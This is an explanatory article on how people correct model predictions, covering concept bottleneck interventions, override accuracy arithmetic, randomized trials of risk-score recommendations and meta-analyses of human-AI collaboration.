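# Human correction of machine predictions: how much it helps and when it fails

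## Two places to correct a prediction

In human correction of machine predictions, a person checks a model's output and changes whatever looks wrong before anyone acts on it. Radiologists can do this with software that grades scans, and demand planners can do it with model forecasts of next month's sales. The person can change either the final answer or one of the intermediate findings the model uses to reach it.

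Take a knee X-ray. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model that grades the severity of osteoarthritis on the scale radiologists use, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. The model does not go straight from the picture to the grade. It first estimates ten clinical findings, among them bone spurs and a narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten numbers alone. Suppose it reports no bone spurs and a low grade, and the doctor looking at the same film sees a spur. She can cross out the grade and write in her own. Or she can change "bone spurs: absent" to "present" and let the model regrade the knee. (The real model scores spurs separately at four points of the joint, on a graded scale. The yes-or-no version is a simplification.)

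In an *override*, a person replaces the model's final prediction or recommendation with their own, for example by writing in a new grade. A *concept* is a human-readable variable, such as "bone spurs present", that the model predicts and then uses to produce its answer. In an *intervention*, a person sets a predicted concept to a new value and the model recomputes its answer.

To override a grade, the doctor has to know the right one, but to intervene she only has to recognize a finding such as a spur, because the model turns findings into grades. Koh and colleagues therefore expect interventions to be useful where people can identify the concepts more easily than the answer. They give the example of birds, since most people can see the color of a wing but few can name the exact species. Intervening gives the doctor less control over the grade than overriding it, because the model determines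 whether and how far the grade changes when she corrects a finding.

A person can also correct both the model's concepts and its final label. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), some participants could switch a model's concepts on and off and watch its predicted label change. They then gave their own classification, which could differ from the model's. Some interventions aren't corrections. A radiologist may flip a finding to learn whether the grade depends on it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) suggests that she may also tell the model about a bone spur as a hint before it processes the image.

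### The concept bottleneck model

The knee model is a *concept bottleneck model*, or CBM. Write x for the input, y for the true answer and c = (c₁, …, cₖ) for the true values of k concepts. The model consists of two functions. The concept predictor g takes the input and returns one number for each concept, ĉ = g(x). The answer predictor f takes those numbers and returns the final prediction:

ŷ = f(g(x))

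The bottleneck is that f never receives x, so the image can affect the answer only through the k concept values.

An intervention on concept j replaces the j-th entry of g(x) with a new value v, leaves the other entries as they were, and applies f again:

ŷ(new) = f(ĉ₁, …, ĉⱼ₋₁, v, ĉⱼ₊₁, …, ĉₖ)

Suppose there are two concepts, spurs and narrowing, and f computes a severity score of 0.2 + 0.9 × spurs + 1.1 × narrowing, rounded to the nearest grade. For one knee, g returns 0.1 for spurs and 0.8 for narrowing, so the score is 1.17 and the model gives grade 1. The doctor sets spurs to 1, which raises the score to 1.98 and the grade to 2. *Propagation* is the passing of a change in one variable through the model to its final answer. Here, raising spurs by 0.9 raised the score by 0.81. If the weight on spurs had been 0.3 instead of 0.9, the same correction would have raised the score from 1.11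 to 1.38, and the grade would have stayed at 1 even though the doctor was right about the spur.

Some models display concepts but cannot carry a change in them through to the answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of a multi-task network, which predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same image, so editing a concept has no effect on the answer. If f receives the image as well as the concepts, the edit does affect the answer, but f may still use information about the spur from the image after the doctor has corrected that concept. The display may look the same in all of these arrangements, so anyone buying or designing such a system should find out which one it has.

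Even in a true bottleneck, it can be unclear which value to enter for a concept that is present. In the bird classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained, f usually took the raw scores that g computes before turning them into probabilities, and no raw score corresponds exactly to "true". They set a present concept to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training and an absent one to the 5th, a choice they call ad hoc. They also changed related concepts together, since a person who reports the color of a wing answers both "is it red?" and "is it black?"

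An intervention in this sense changes a number inside the model, not the patient. Koh and colleagues imagine a case where severe arthritis is correlated with swelling but swelling does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient would not produce arthritis, but correcting the model when it misses swelling can still improve its arthritis grade, because swelling is good evidence of severe arthritis.

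The design now extends beyond images. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that when a language model answers a fixed list of questions about an input and a rule maps the answers to a decision, the two together are also a concept bottleneck model, with the questions as its concepts.

Training a CBM normally takes examples that carry both concept labels and an answer, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

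- *Independent* training fits f to the true concept values and, separately, fits g to predict those values from the input. The two functions meet for the first time when the model goes into use.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, mistakes included.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimizing a weighted sum, (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts). The number λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. As it shrinks toward zero, the model turns into an ordinary network with nothing tying its middle layer to the named concepts.

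The choice of training scheme affects corrections because only independent training uses true concept values to train f. Under the other two schemes, f learns from the output of g. If that output never exceeds 0.7 for spurs, for example, a doctor's correction to 1 gives f a value outside the range it was trained on. Joint training also allows *leakage*, in which a predicted concept carries information beyond its own true value.

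### Corrections taken from the answer key

Testing interventions with doctors is slow and expensive, so Koh and colleagues simulated the expert using a dataset that already had concept labels. Their simulated expert, which they call an oracle, looks up the true value of any concept for a test case and replaces the model's prediction with it. An *oracle intervention* is therefore one whose value comes from the dataset's labels instead of a person's judgment. Their knee test set held 11,320 observations, and a computer can correct one finding in all of them, then two, then all ten, without anyone recruiting a radiologist.

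Such a test is a good way to measure whether f produces better answers when given correct concept values, but it doesn't measure whether a person would pick the right concept to check or read it correctly. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on what corrections could do for that model than to a forecast of what they will do in a clinic. Koh and colleagues took their knee results as a hint that a radiologist and the model together might beat either alone, and added that showing this would require more careful human studies.

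The labels are also less reliable than the word "oracle" suggests. For the knees, two radiologists assessed the overall grade and the joint space narrowing, and a procedure settled certain disagreements, but a single reader assessed all the other findings. Patients who never reached the usual threshold for arthritis were not assessed for most findings, and the researchers filled in the missing values with zeros.

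One crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds provided each bird label, and the labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. The oracle then corrects the model's concepts for a photograph by using the labels for the bird's species, leaving out parts of the bird that the photograph does not show. But the species is what the model is supposed to predict, so a person who could correct concepts this way would not need the model. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and real birds of the same species differ.

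This matters because the bird dataset is widely used. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird photographs and 6 used the knee X-rays. Some of those 72 may not have taken their labels from a species-level vote. Still, Skirzyński and colleagues list noisy, missing and subjective concept labels among the dataset's problems, and they see no clear practical purpose in correcting a bird's attributes.

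Oracle interventions remain common in 2026, sometimes described as human intervention. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a user who overwrites wrong concepts, but simulates that user with the dataset's labels. The main "human intervention" experiment in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the value of every concept labeled as present, across two whole test sets. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a classifier that works from a text caption of the image, and its test of human intervention adds to the caption the top-ranked concept of the image's true class. On images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the classifier responds to the added words, but very little evidence of what a person would gain, since the person would have to know the class to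 choose the words.

Trials with people came late. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe their study as the first in which people and a CBM worked on a task together. They recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, and 104 lay participants who played blackjack. A year later, Bogani and colleagues, whose study had 705 participants, still described such user studies as limited.

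### Where the research comes from

Research on overrides is much older. It grew out of a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which compared clinical prediction, where an expert combines the evidence in their head, with statistical prediction, where a formula combines it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report close to 140 such comparisons, with the formula ahead in nearly all of them. In one, on parole in Pennsylvania, interviewers' ratings of prisoners were almost unrelated to what the parolees did over the following year (the largest correlation was .06). A formula using three facts from the record reached .22, which is still poor.

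Those studies compared people's predictions with a formula's. In an override, a person sees the formula's output and can try to improve on it. Dawes and colleagues knew of only a few experiments of this kind, from 1966, 1968 and 1986, and in those the person and formula together did worse than the formula alone. In the 1968 experiment, by Lewis Goldberg, experts received a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis using a personality test, but their judgments were less valid than the rule.

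The best argument for allowing overrides anyway is that people often have information the formula lacks. Dawes and colleagues grant that in the medical studies where clinicians predicted better, the clinicians had seen the patient, though they suspect that a formula given the same observations would have done as well. In sales forecasting, a planner may know of a promotion next month that the statistical forecast leaves out. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer and three other British-based companies, whose staff had adjusted 75% of them on average. In the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, but more than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction.

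Concept interventions have a shorter history. Models that predict through named attributes existed by 2009, for recognizing faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 and explored correcting the attributes while the model is in use, which earlier work had not done. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, later work has studied when and where to intervene and how to make interventions more effective.

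Research on overrides and research on concept interventions share one question, which is whether the final outcome improves. It is easy to answer a different question by accident. A doctor who corrects the bone-spur entry has made that entry right, and the accuracy of the concepts goes up by definition. Skirzyński and colleagues instead define the benefit of an intervention by the final label. With c̃ for the concept values after correction, it is

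P(f(c̃) = y) − P(f(g(x)) = y),

the chance of a right answer with the corrections minus the chance without them. For a demand planner, the equivalent is the error of the adjusted forecast, measured against the sales that followed, compared with the error of the forecast left alone. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, put the question in just these terms: adjusting takes considerable management time, but does it make forecasts more accurate?

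Correcting a model's concepts can fail to improve its prediction, or make it worse, even when every correction is true. Koh and colleagues trained one knee model with little weight on the concepts, and replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error of the grade. Greater agreement between person and model also doesn't guarantee more accurate answers. In trials by Furby and colleagues, people using a concept bottleneck model came to agree with it more than people using a standard network agreed with theirs, but the accuracy of their answers did not significantly improve.

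## How to measure whether corrections help

A correction changes a model's accuracy in one of two ways. It turns a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one. (Swapping one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy where it was.) The *fix rate*, r, is the share of the model's errors that correction puts right. The *spoil rate*, s, is the share of its correct answers that correction makes wrong. If the model alone is right on a share a of cases, it is wrong on the remaining 1 − a, so

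change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − a·s

and correction helps only if

r / s > a / (1 − a).

A reviewer who fixes 40% of a model's errors and spoils only 5% of its correct answers can still lower its accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 cases she fixes 40 of its 100 errors but spoils 45 of its 900 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

The required ratio climbs steeply as the model improves:

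| Model accuracy | Fix rate must exceed spoil rate by a factor of | Break-even spoil rate for a reviewer who fixes 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

A review step that improved accuracy with last year's model can reduce it with this year's better model, even if the reviewers are as good as before.

The formula gives equal weight to fixing a case and spoiling one. If spoiling a case does twice as much harm as fixing one does good, the required ratio doubles.

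### Counting from the overrides

An organization often has a list of overrides but no list of the model's errors. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, start from the overrides and arrive at the same total:

change in accuracy = override rate × (rescue rate − regression rate)

The rescue rate is the share of overrides that replace a wrong answer with a right one, and the regression rate is the share that do the reverse. They differ from the fix rate, which is a share of the model's errors, and the spoil rate, which is a share of its correct answers. If the reviewer above made 85 overrides, her rescue rate is 47% and her regression rate is 53%. For a yes-or-no decision, every override is a rescue or a regression, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Neither rate includes the errors the person left alone.

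Ma and Zhang studied corrections made by language models rather than people, but their results show why both rates are worth reporting. On 150 competition mathematics questions, they replaced a model's majority answer when enough of eight computer programs, written by the same model, agreed on a different one. Requiring five programs to agree raised accuracy by 2.15 percentage points, and requiring six raised it by 2.59. The gains are similar, but the five-program rule replaced correct answers with wrong ones in 0.67 of every 100 cases, while the six-program rule never did.

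The number of overrides alone shows little about whether they help. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) proposes that banks whose staff override statistical credit ratings compare their override rate with the rating model's natural error rate. That error rate follows from how well the model separates good borrowers from bad. If a model errs on 10% of cases and staff change 30%, at least two-thirds of the changes cannot be correcting errors.

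People's overall accuracy also tends to overstate the fix rate, because people tend to struggle with the same cases as the model. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people who did not see the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly and on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Replacing the model's answers with theirs would thus have a fix rate of 50.5% and a spoil rate of 33.7%, which helps only if the model's accuracy is below about 60%. When people saw the model's prediction, they did 8.7% worse on the images it got wrong and 5.1% better on the ones it got right, so both rates need to be measured with people who see what they will see in practice.

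### A check on published figures

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports both rates alongside the accuracy, so we can test the formula on its figures. The edit adds the same amount to every concept labeled as present. ImageNet contains everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and CUB is the set of bird photographs from the previous section.

| Test set and size of edit | Accuracy before | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
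|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mild | 81.74% | 41.08% | 2.67% | 87.06% |
| ImageNet, four times as large | 81.74% | 52.81% | 17.28% | 77.26% |
| CUB, mild | 76.46% | 60.67% | 9.92% | 83.16% |
| CUB, four times as large | 76.46% | 59.43% | 24.46% | 71.74% |

For the mild edit on ImageNet, the formula gives 0.1826 × 0.4108 − 0.8174 × 0.0267 = 0.0532, which raises accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. For the mild edit on CUB it gives 6.70 points, which again matches the measured gain. A fix rate can mislead when it is reported alone. For example, the larger edit on ImageNet fixed more errors than the mild edit but left 2,240 more images wrong than no edit, because its fix rate was 3.1 times its spoil rate and, at the model's accuracy, had to be 4.5 times to break even.

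These were oracle interventions, and the labels may also reveal information about the true class. The training labels came from an object detector that searched each image only for concepts on the list for its true class. If the researchers labeled the test images the same way, knowing which concepts are "present" narrows down the class. A side experiment suggests that this information helps a lot. Deleting every concept that was not on the true class's list, without correcting anything, raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%.

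The researchers did test one alternative explanation, which is that raising a handful of concept values might help whichever concepts they were. In their *permuted-label control*, they shuffled which label went with which concept, using five random shuffles. Each image kept the same number of positive labels, and the overall frequencies of the concepts stayed the same, but the label for "striped fur" might now raise the value for "metal handle". Accuracy came out at 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB, below the unedited model in both cases. So the gain does depend on matching each label to its own concept. The control cannot separate true information about the concepts from a hint about the class, though, because shuffling the labels destroys both. (Another control, which feeds a model's own answers back to it as if they were corrections, comes up later with leakage.)

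### Better than what?

Suppose a doctor alone is right on 80% of scans, a model alone on 90%, and the doctor using the model on 87%. The doctor using the model is seven points more accurate than the doctor alone but three points less accurate than the model alone, so a vendor can truthfully report a gain and a critic a loss.

Comparing the results of doctor and model together with those of the doctor alone shows whether she should have the model. This comparison is the relevant one if the law or the hospital requires a doctor to decide. Comparing the joint results with those of the model alone shows whether letting her change its output improves them, which is what the fix-and-spoil formula measures. *Synergy* means that the two together do better than either alone, and the meta-analysis in the next section applies this stricter test. The example shows no synergy, even though the model helped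 the doctor.

Ma and Zhang found the same pattern between language models. When either of two stronger models could override the weakest of the three, the pair sometimes beat the weakest model but was less accurate than the stronger model alone. Someone who compared those pairs only with the weakest model could have recommended an arrangement that was more expensive and less accurate than the stronger model alone. Combining the two stronger models showed no clear improvement over the better one alone.

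Concept bottleneck models need a further baseline, an unrestricted model trained on the same data without having to go through named concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore use a second measure beside the change in accuracy defined in the previous section. It compares the corrected model with the unrestricted one, often called a black box and written u here:

gain over a black box = P(f(c̃) = y) − P(u(x) = y)

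The change in accuracy after correction shows whether correcting a model helps. The gain, which is the corrected model's accuracy minus that of a black-box network, shows whether building the model was worthwhile. The two can have opposite signs. Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of two types of fictional robots, which differ in body parts such as the shape of the head. A black-box network identified the type with 88% accuracy. A concept bottleneck model that used the concepts from the true rule improved from 84.5% to 92.0% once every concept was right, which put it ahead of the network. They then trained another concept bottleneck model on the concepts that annotators would list after seeing only a sample of the robots. Correction raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still about two points below the black-box network.

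The gain compares a model that has an expert's help with a black box that has none, although an expert could override the black box too. Skirzyński and colleagues argue that experts have trouble correcting a black box because they cannot check how it reached its prediction. This claim about people is plausible, but the fairest test would give the same expert the same amount of time with each system.

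Corrections also take time, which accuracy leaves out. For tasks where the model handles easy cases and defers the rest to a person, Skirzyński and colleagues subtract the checking from the benefit:

work saved = share of cases the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks per case

One experiment used a model that decides whether a completed Sudoku is valid by checking 27 rules, one for each row, column and block. The model had to be 99% accurate on the boards it decided. On blurry images, verifying every rule on the deferred boards raised the share the model could decide from 58.8% to 88.5%. The work saved rose only from 58.8% to 66.6%, because the work of verifying the rules offset most of the gain.

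### What a log of overrides leaves out

An ordinary log is sometimes enough to measure whether corrections help. A company learns next month's sales whichever forecast its planner chose, so if it stored both the statistical forecast and the adjusted one, it can compare their errors. For a concept bottleneck model, the log would contain the model's answer before and after each intervention. If the true answer later becomes known for every case, the fix and spoil rates can be calculated from the log.

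The same log is a poor guide to what would happen under a different policy. People choose which cases to change, presumably those where they have a reason to. If 70% of a planner's overrides improved the forecast, the rate might be different for another hundred, because those would be cases she had already looked at and left alone. The log also doesn't show what she would have forecast without seeing the model's number.

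Sometimes an accident provides a better comparison. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare call workers who decided which reports to "screen in" for investigation, using a risk score that was sometimes miscalculated. The researchers compared the score workers saw with the correct one. When the correct score would have made screening in mandatory but the score shown was more than 12 points too low, workers screened in the report about as often as when it was correctly shown as mandatory. The workers hadn't chosen which scores would be wrong, so this is good evidence that they noticed something other than the score. It is weaker evidence that their decisions were better for the children, because even a correct score is only a prediction.

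In many settings, the decision itself determines whether the true answer ever becomes known, which is called the *selective labels problem*. For example, a judge at a bail hearing can release a defendant on a signature, with no deposit, or require cash bail. The court learns whether he would return for trial on a signature alone only if she releases him that way. When a judge overrides a recommendation to release, the log therefore has no outcome that could show whether she was right.

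### Randomizing who gets the recommendation

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) avoid both difficulties in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by showing the decision-maker the recommendation in a random selection of cases. Randomizing makes the cases with and without a recommendation alike on average, so nobody's choice of cases distorts the comparison. The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision, so the person whose case it is must not know whether the decision-maker saw one.

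Randomization makes the missing outcomes cancel when the two groups' mistakes are compared. A mistake is either releasing someone who goes on to offend or requiring cash from someone who would not have offended. If each group has 1,000 cases, some number G of the people in each would not offend if released. Nobody knows G, but randomization makes it about the same in both groups.

Without the recommendation, the judge releases 600 people who stay out of trouble and 100 who offend. She therefore requires cash unnecessarily from G − 600 people, and her mistakes total G − 600 + 100 = G − 500. With the recommendation, she releases 625 who stay out of trouble and 95 who offend, so her mistakes total G − 530. The recommendation prevents 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases, whatever G is. We can therefore use this design to measure the difference between the two error rates, though not either rate itself.

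Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder because the algorithm never decided cases by itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history that leads to a recommendation of cash bail or release. In the 943 hearings where the judge did not see the assessment, she released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and whether they went on to offend is on record. She also required cash from 89 people for whom it recommended release, and there is no record of whether they would have offended if she had followed that recommendation. She could have been right about all 89 or none of them, so the data can only place the difference between judge and algorithm within a range, though that range may be narrow enough to show which did better.

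Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change her error rate. The algorithm alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. The judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of hearings when she could see it, compared with 30.1% when she could not. A study that measured only agreement could have mistaken this increase for an improvement in accuracy.

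### When people change with exposure

Randomizing case by case assumes that seeing the score in one hearing does not affect the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this. The Dane County trial had a single judge, who saw the score only when the case number was even. A judge who sees the score in half her cases may keep to her usual routine and largely ignore it, but she might come to rely on it if she saw it in every case.

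Suppose a judge would raise the share of people who must pay cash by 20 percentage points if she followed every recommendation from an algorithm. When she and the algorithm disagree, she follows it 50% of the time if she sees scores in half her cases and 70% of the time if she sees them in all. A trial that randomizes case by case would then find an effect of 10 points, while adopting the tool everywhere would have an effect of 14. The trial can also overestimate the effect if frequent high-risk warnings tire the judge and she follows them less often, because she sees fewer warnings in the trial than she would in full use.

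Raji and Liu propose randomizing the decision-makers as well, so that some judges see the score in most or all of their cases and others in few or none. They simulated this with the Dane County data and found that the estimated effect on decisions could change as much as tenfold for non-white female defendants but barely changed for white male defendants. The simulated judges behaved as the theory assumes, so the result shows only how large the bias could be. An earlier analysis of the trial had tested for effects of one case on the next and found none. Raji and Liu reply that this test shuffled the order of the cases without changing the share that had a score, so it could not detect a judge who responds to that share.

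Randomizing judges still gives only one overall effect, and that effect can hide a change over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some decision-makers always have the tool, some never do, some receive it at staggered dates, and others lose it at staggered dates. At any given date, four comparisons are then possible:

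- People who have had the tool all along, against people who have never had it, give the total effect of adopting it.
- People receiving it for the first time, against people who have never had it, give the immediate effect.
- People who have had it all along, against people receiving it for the first time, give the effect of getting used to it.
- People who have just lost it, against people who never had it, show whether using it made them better or worse at deciding unaided.

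The total effect is the immediate effect plus the effect of getting used to the tool. A tool whose benefit fades needs a different remedy from one that people must learn to use. Measuring the two effects separately does not show whether a benefit faded because people began to accept everything or to ignore everything, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over time.

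The drawback is that such a trial needs many decision-makers. In simulations where people gradually came to trust the tool too much, the double wedge needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average total effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. If only the total effect matters, randomizing people to always or never have the tool takes fewer decision-makers. When colleagues are likely to influence each other's view of the tool, the trial may have to randomize whole hospitals or departments instead of individuals.

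## What experiments find when people have the final say

On average, people who see a model's answer before giving their own do better than people without the model, but worse than either the person or the model alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

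### What 106 experiments add up to

Vaccaro and her co-authors accepted only original experiments that reported how well people performed alone, the model alone, and people with the model. A paper also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough detail to work these out. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers contained 106 experiments, which produced 370 separate results because many tried several versions of a tool or scored it in several ways. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's output, so the results are mostly evidence about people's ability to override a model.

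Some experiments measured accuracy, and others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with the model − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

Small samples tend to exaggerate differences, and the factor J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for this. If people using a model get 69% right on average, the baseline is 73%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is about −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

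| People using the model, compared with | Results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of person or model alone | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the model was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The same, in decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
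| People alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The model alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

The typical combination of person and model did much better than the weaker of the two alone (g = 1.14) and slightly worse than the stronger. Fix and spoil rates describe how the combination compares with the model alone, and the average gain in that comparison is uncertain enough that it could be zero.

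Within that average, giving people the final say reduced accuracy where the model was better alone, but the combination beat both where people were better alone. The break-even ratio explains part of this difference because it rises with the model's accuracy. Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this explanation with an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and model accuracy (73%) on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. The break-even ratio was 2.7 in both tasks, so it can't explain the difference. To beat the model by 17 points on the birds, participants must have fixed at least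 63% of its errors. On the hotel reviews, they changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they fixed any errors. The explanation fits these numbers, but Vaccaro and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and nobody randomly assigned whether people or the model would be more accurate.

Combinations of people and models did significantly better in creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, than in decision tasks, where they chose among options or gave a number. With only 34 results from creation tasks, though, the gain in those tasks could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks went better because creative work includes routine parts that a model can do while the person supplies the idea. Showing people the model's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

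Only three experiments split the work between person and model in advance, and one of them resembles a concept intervention. In that one, physical therapists reviewed a model's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on individual features, and the model then produced the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the model without their input. In another of the three, people edited summaries that a model had drafted, and these scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch.

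A particular tool could do much better or worse than the average of −0.23, because about 98% of the variation among the results reflects something other than sampling error. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% of the results showed synergy. Tests found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 is probably too high. They found no sign of it in the comparison with the better party.

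The experiments are also old for this field. As models improve, they outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where giving people the final say made results worse. Yet results improved by year, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, perhaps because researchers were designing better ways to combine people and models. The 2023 figure is not significantly different from zero.

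### Why no simple rule is safe

Some of the difficulty would remain even if people made no psychological mistakes. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and a model that each give a probability that the answer is yes. Both are *calibrated*, meaning that when either one gives a probability of 60%, the answer is yes 60% of the time. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a final yes or no, for instance by averaging them and rounding.

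Here is a small case that meets those conditions. Two hospitals each have 100 patients who may have a disease.

| Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Patients | Have the disease in hospital A | Have the disease in hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 | 30 |

In each hospital, the doctor gives 50 patients a 60% chance of having the disease, and 30 of them have it. She gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them have it. So she is calibrated, and the model is too. Following either one alone gives the right answer for 70 patients out of 100.

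Averaging the two probabilities gives 40% whenever doctor and model disagree, so the answer is no. That is right for all 20 disagreements in hospital B, where accuracy rises to 80%, but wrong for all 20 in hospital A, where accuracy falls to 60%, below either party alone. Going with whoever is more confident gives the same answers, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is. Nobody can tell from the probabilities alone which hospital they are in.

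Peng and colleagues prove that for every such rule there is a population like hospital A's, where the rule does worse than every party, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. For each party, they find a pair of probabilities where the rule goes against that party, and build a set of cases in which doing so is a mistake. They then combine these sets to form the population.

The theorem leaves one exception. Following a calibrated party is always safe when it gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. One party can therefore make every decision except those the other is certain are mistakes. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a probability that is right over all cases may be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees.

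Synergy is still possible, and hospital B achieves it with plain averaging, but the theorem shows that calibrated probabilities alone can't guarantee it. If hospital A recorded both sets of predictions and the eventual diagnoses, it would find that patients always had the disease when the two predictions disagreed. It could then answer yes in those cases and also reach 80%. Combining predictions can also work when errors are independent, as in a jury vote, but the errors of a doctor and a model looking at the same film aren't guaranteed to be. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no accuracy. For squared error, which penalizes a probability by its squared distance from the truth, the average never does worse than the worse of the two.

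### Letting people find out who was right

People need to learn where they are better than the model and where they are worse, but they had little chance to in most of the pooled experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers and recorded whether participants had practice trials, how many cases they saw, and whether they got *outcome feedback*, meaning they saw the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session, no practice, 30 cases and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any of their conditions, and these supplied 98 of the 370 results.

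The combination of person and model scored 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, relative to the better of the two alone. The evidence for a real difference between these scores was weak. The Bayes factor was 2.36, meaning the data were a little more than twice as likely if there was a difference as if there was none.

Feedback made much more difference when people also saw an explanation of the model's output. With both, g was 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), and the Bayes factor for a difference was 21. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against what happened.

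This reading is plausible and fits the theorem, since outcomes reveal how a person's errors and a model's errors overlap. But it rests on only 24 results that had both features, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback to participants. Studies with feedback may differ in other ways that matter, although the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other study features one at a time. Berger and colleagues also count 172 results with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues count 142.

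The reanalysis weakens the claim that people with the final say generally lose accuracy, but it does not show that feedback would reverse the loss. Feedback should be easiest to provide for predictions such as sales forecasts, whose outcomes are known within weeks. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn little from feedback that is late or noisy.

### Errors that people leave alone

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, which keeps the fix rate low. People did this in the image experiment from *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, and a tool's layout may encourage it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Its users press one button to confirm the assessment or another to change it, without first entering their own judgment. They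 agree with it 96.8% of the time.

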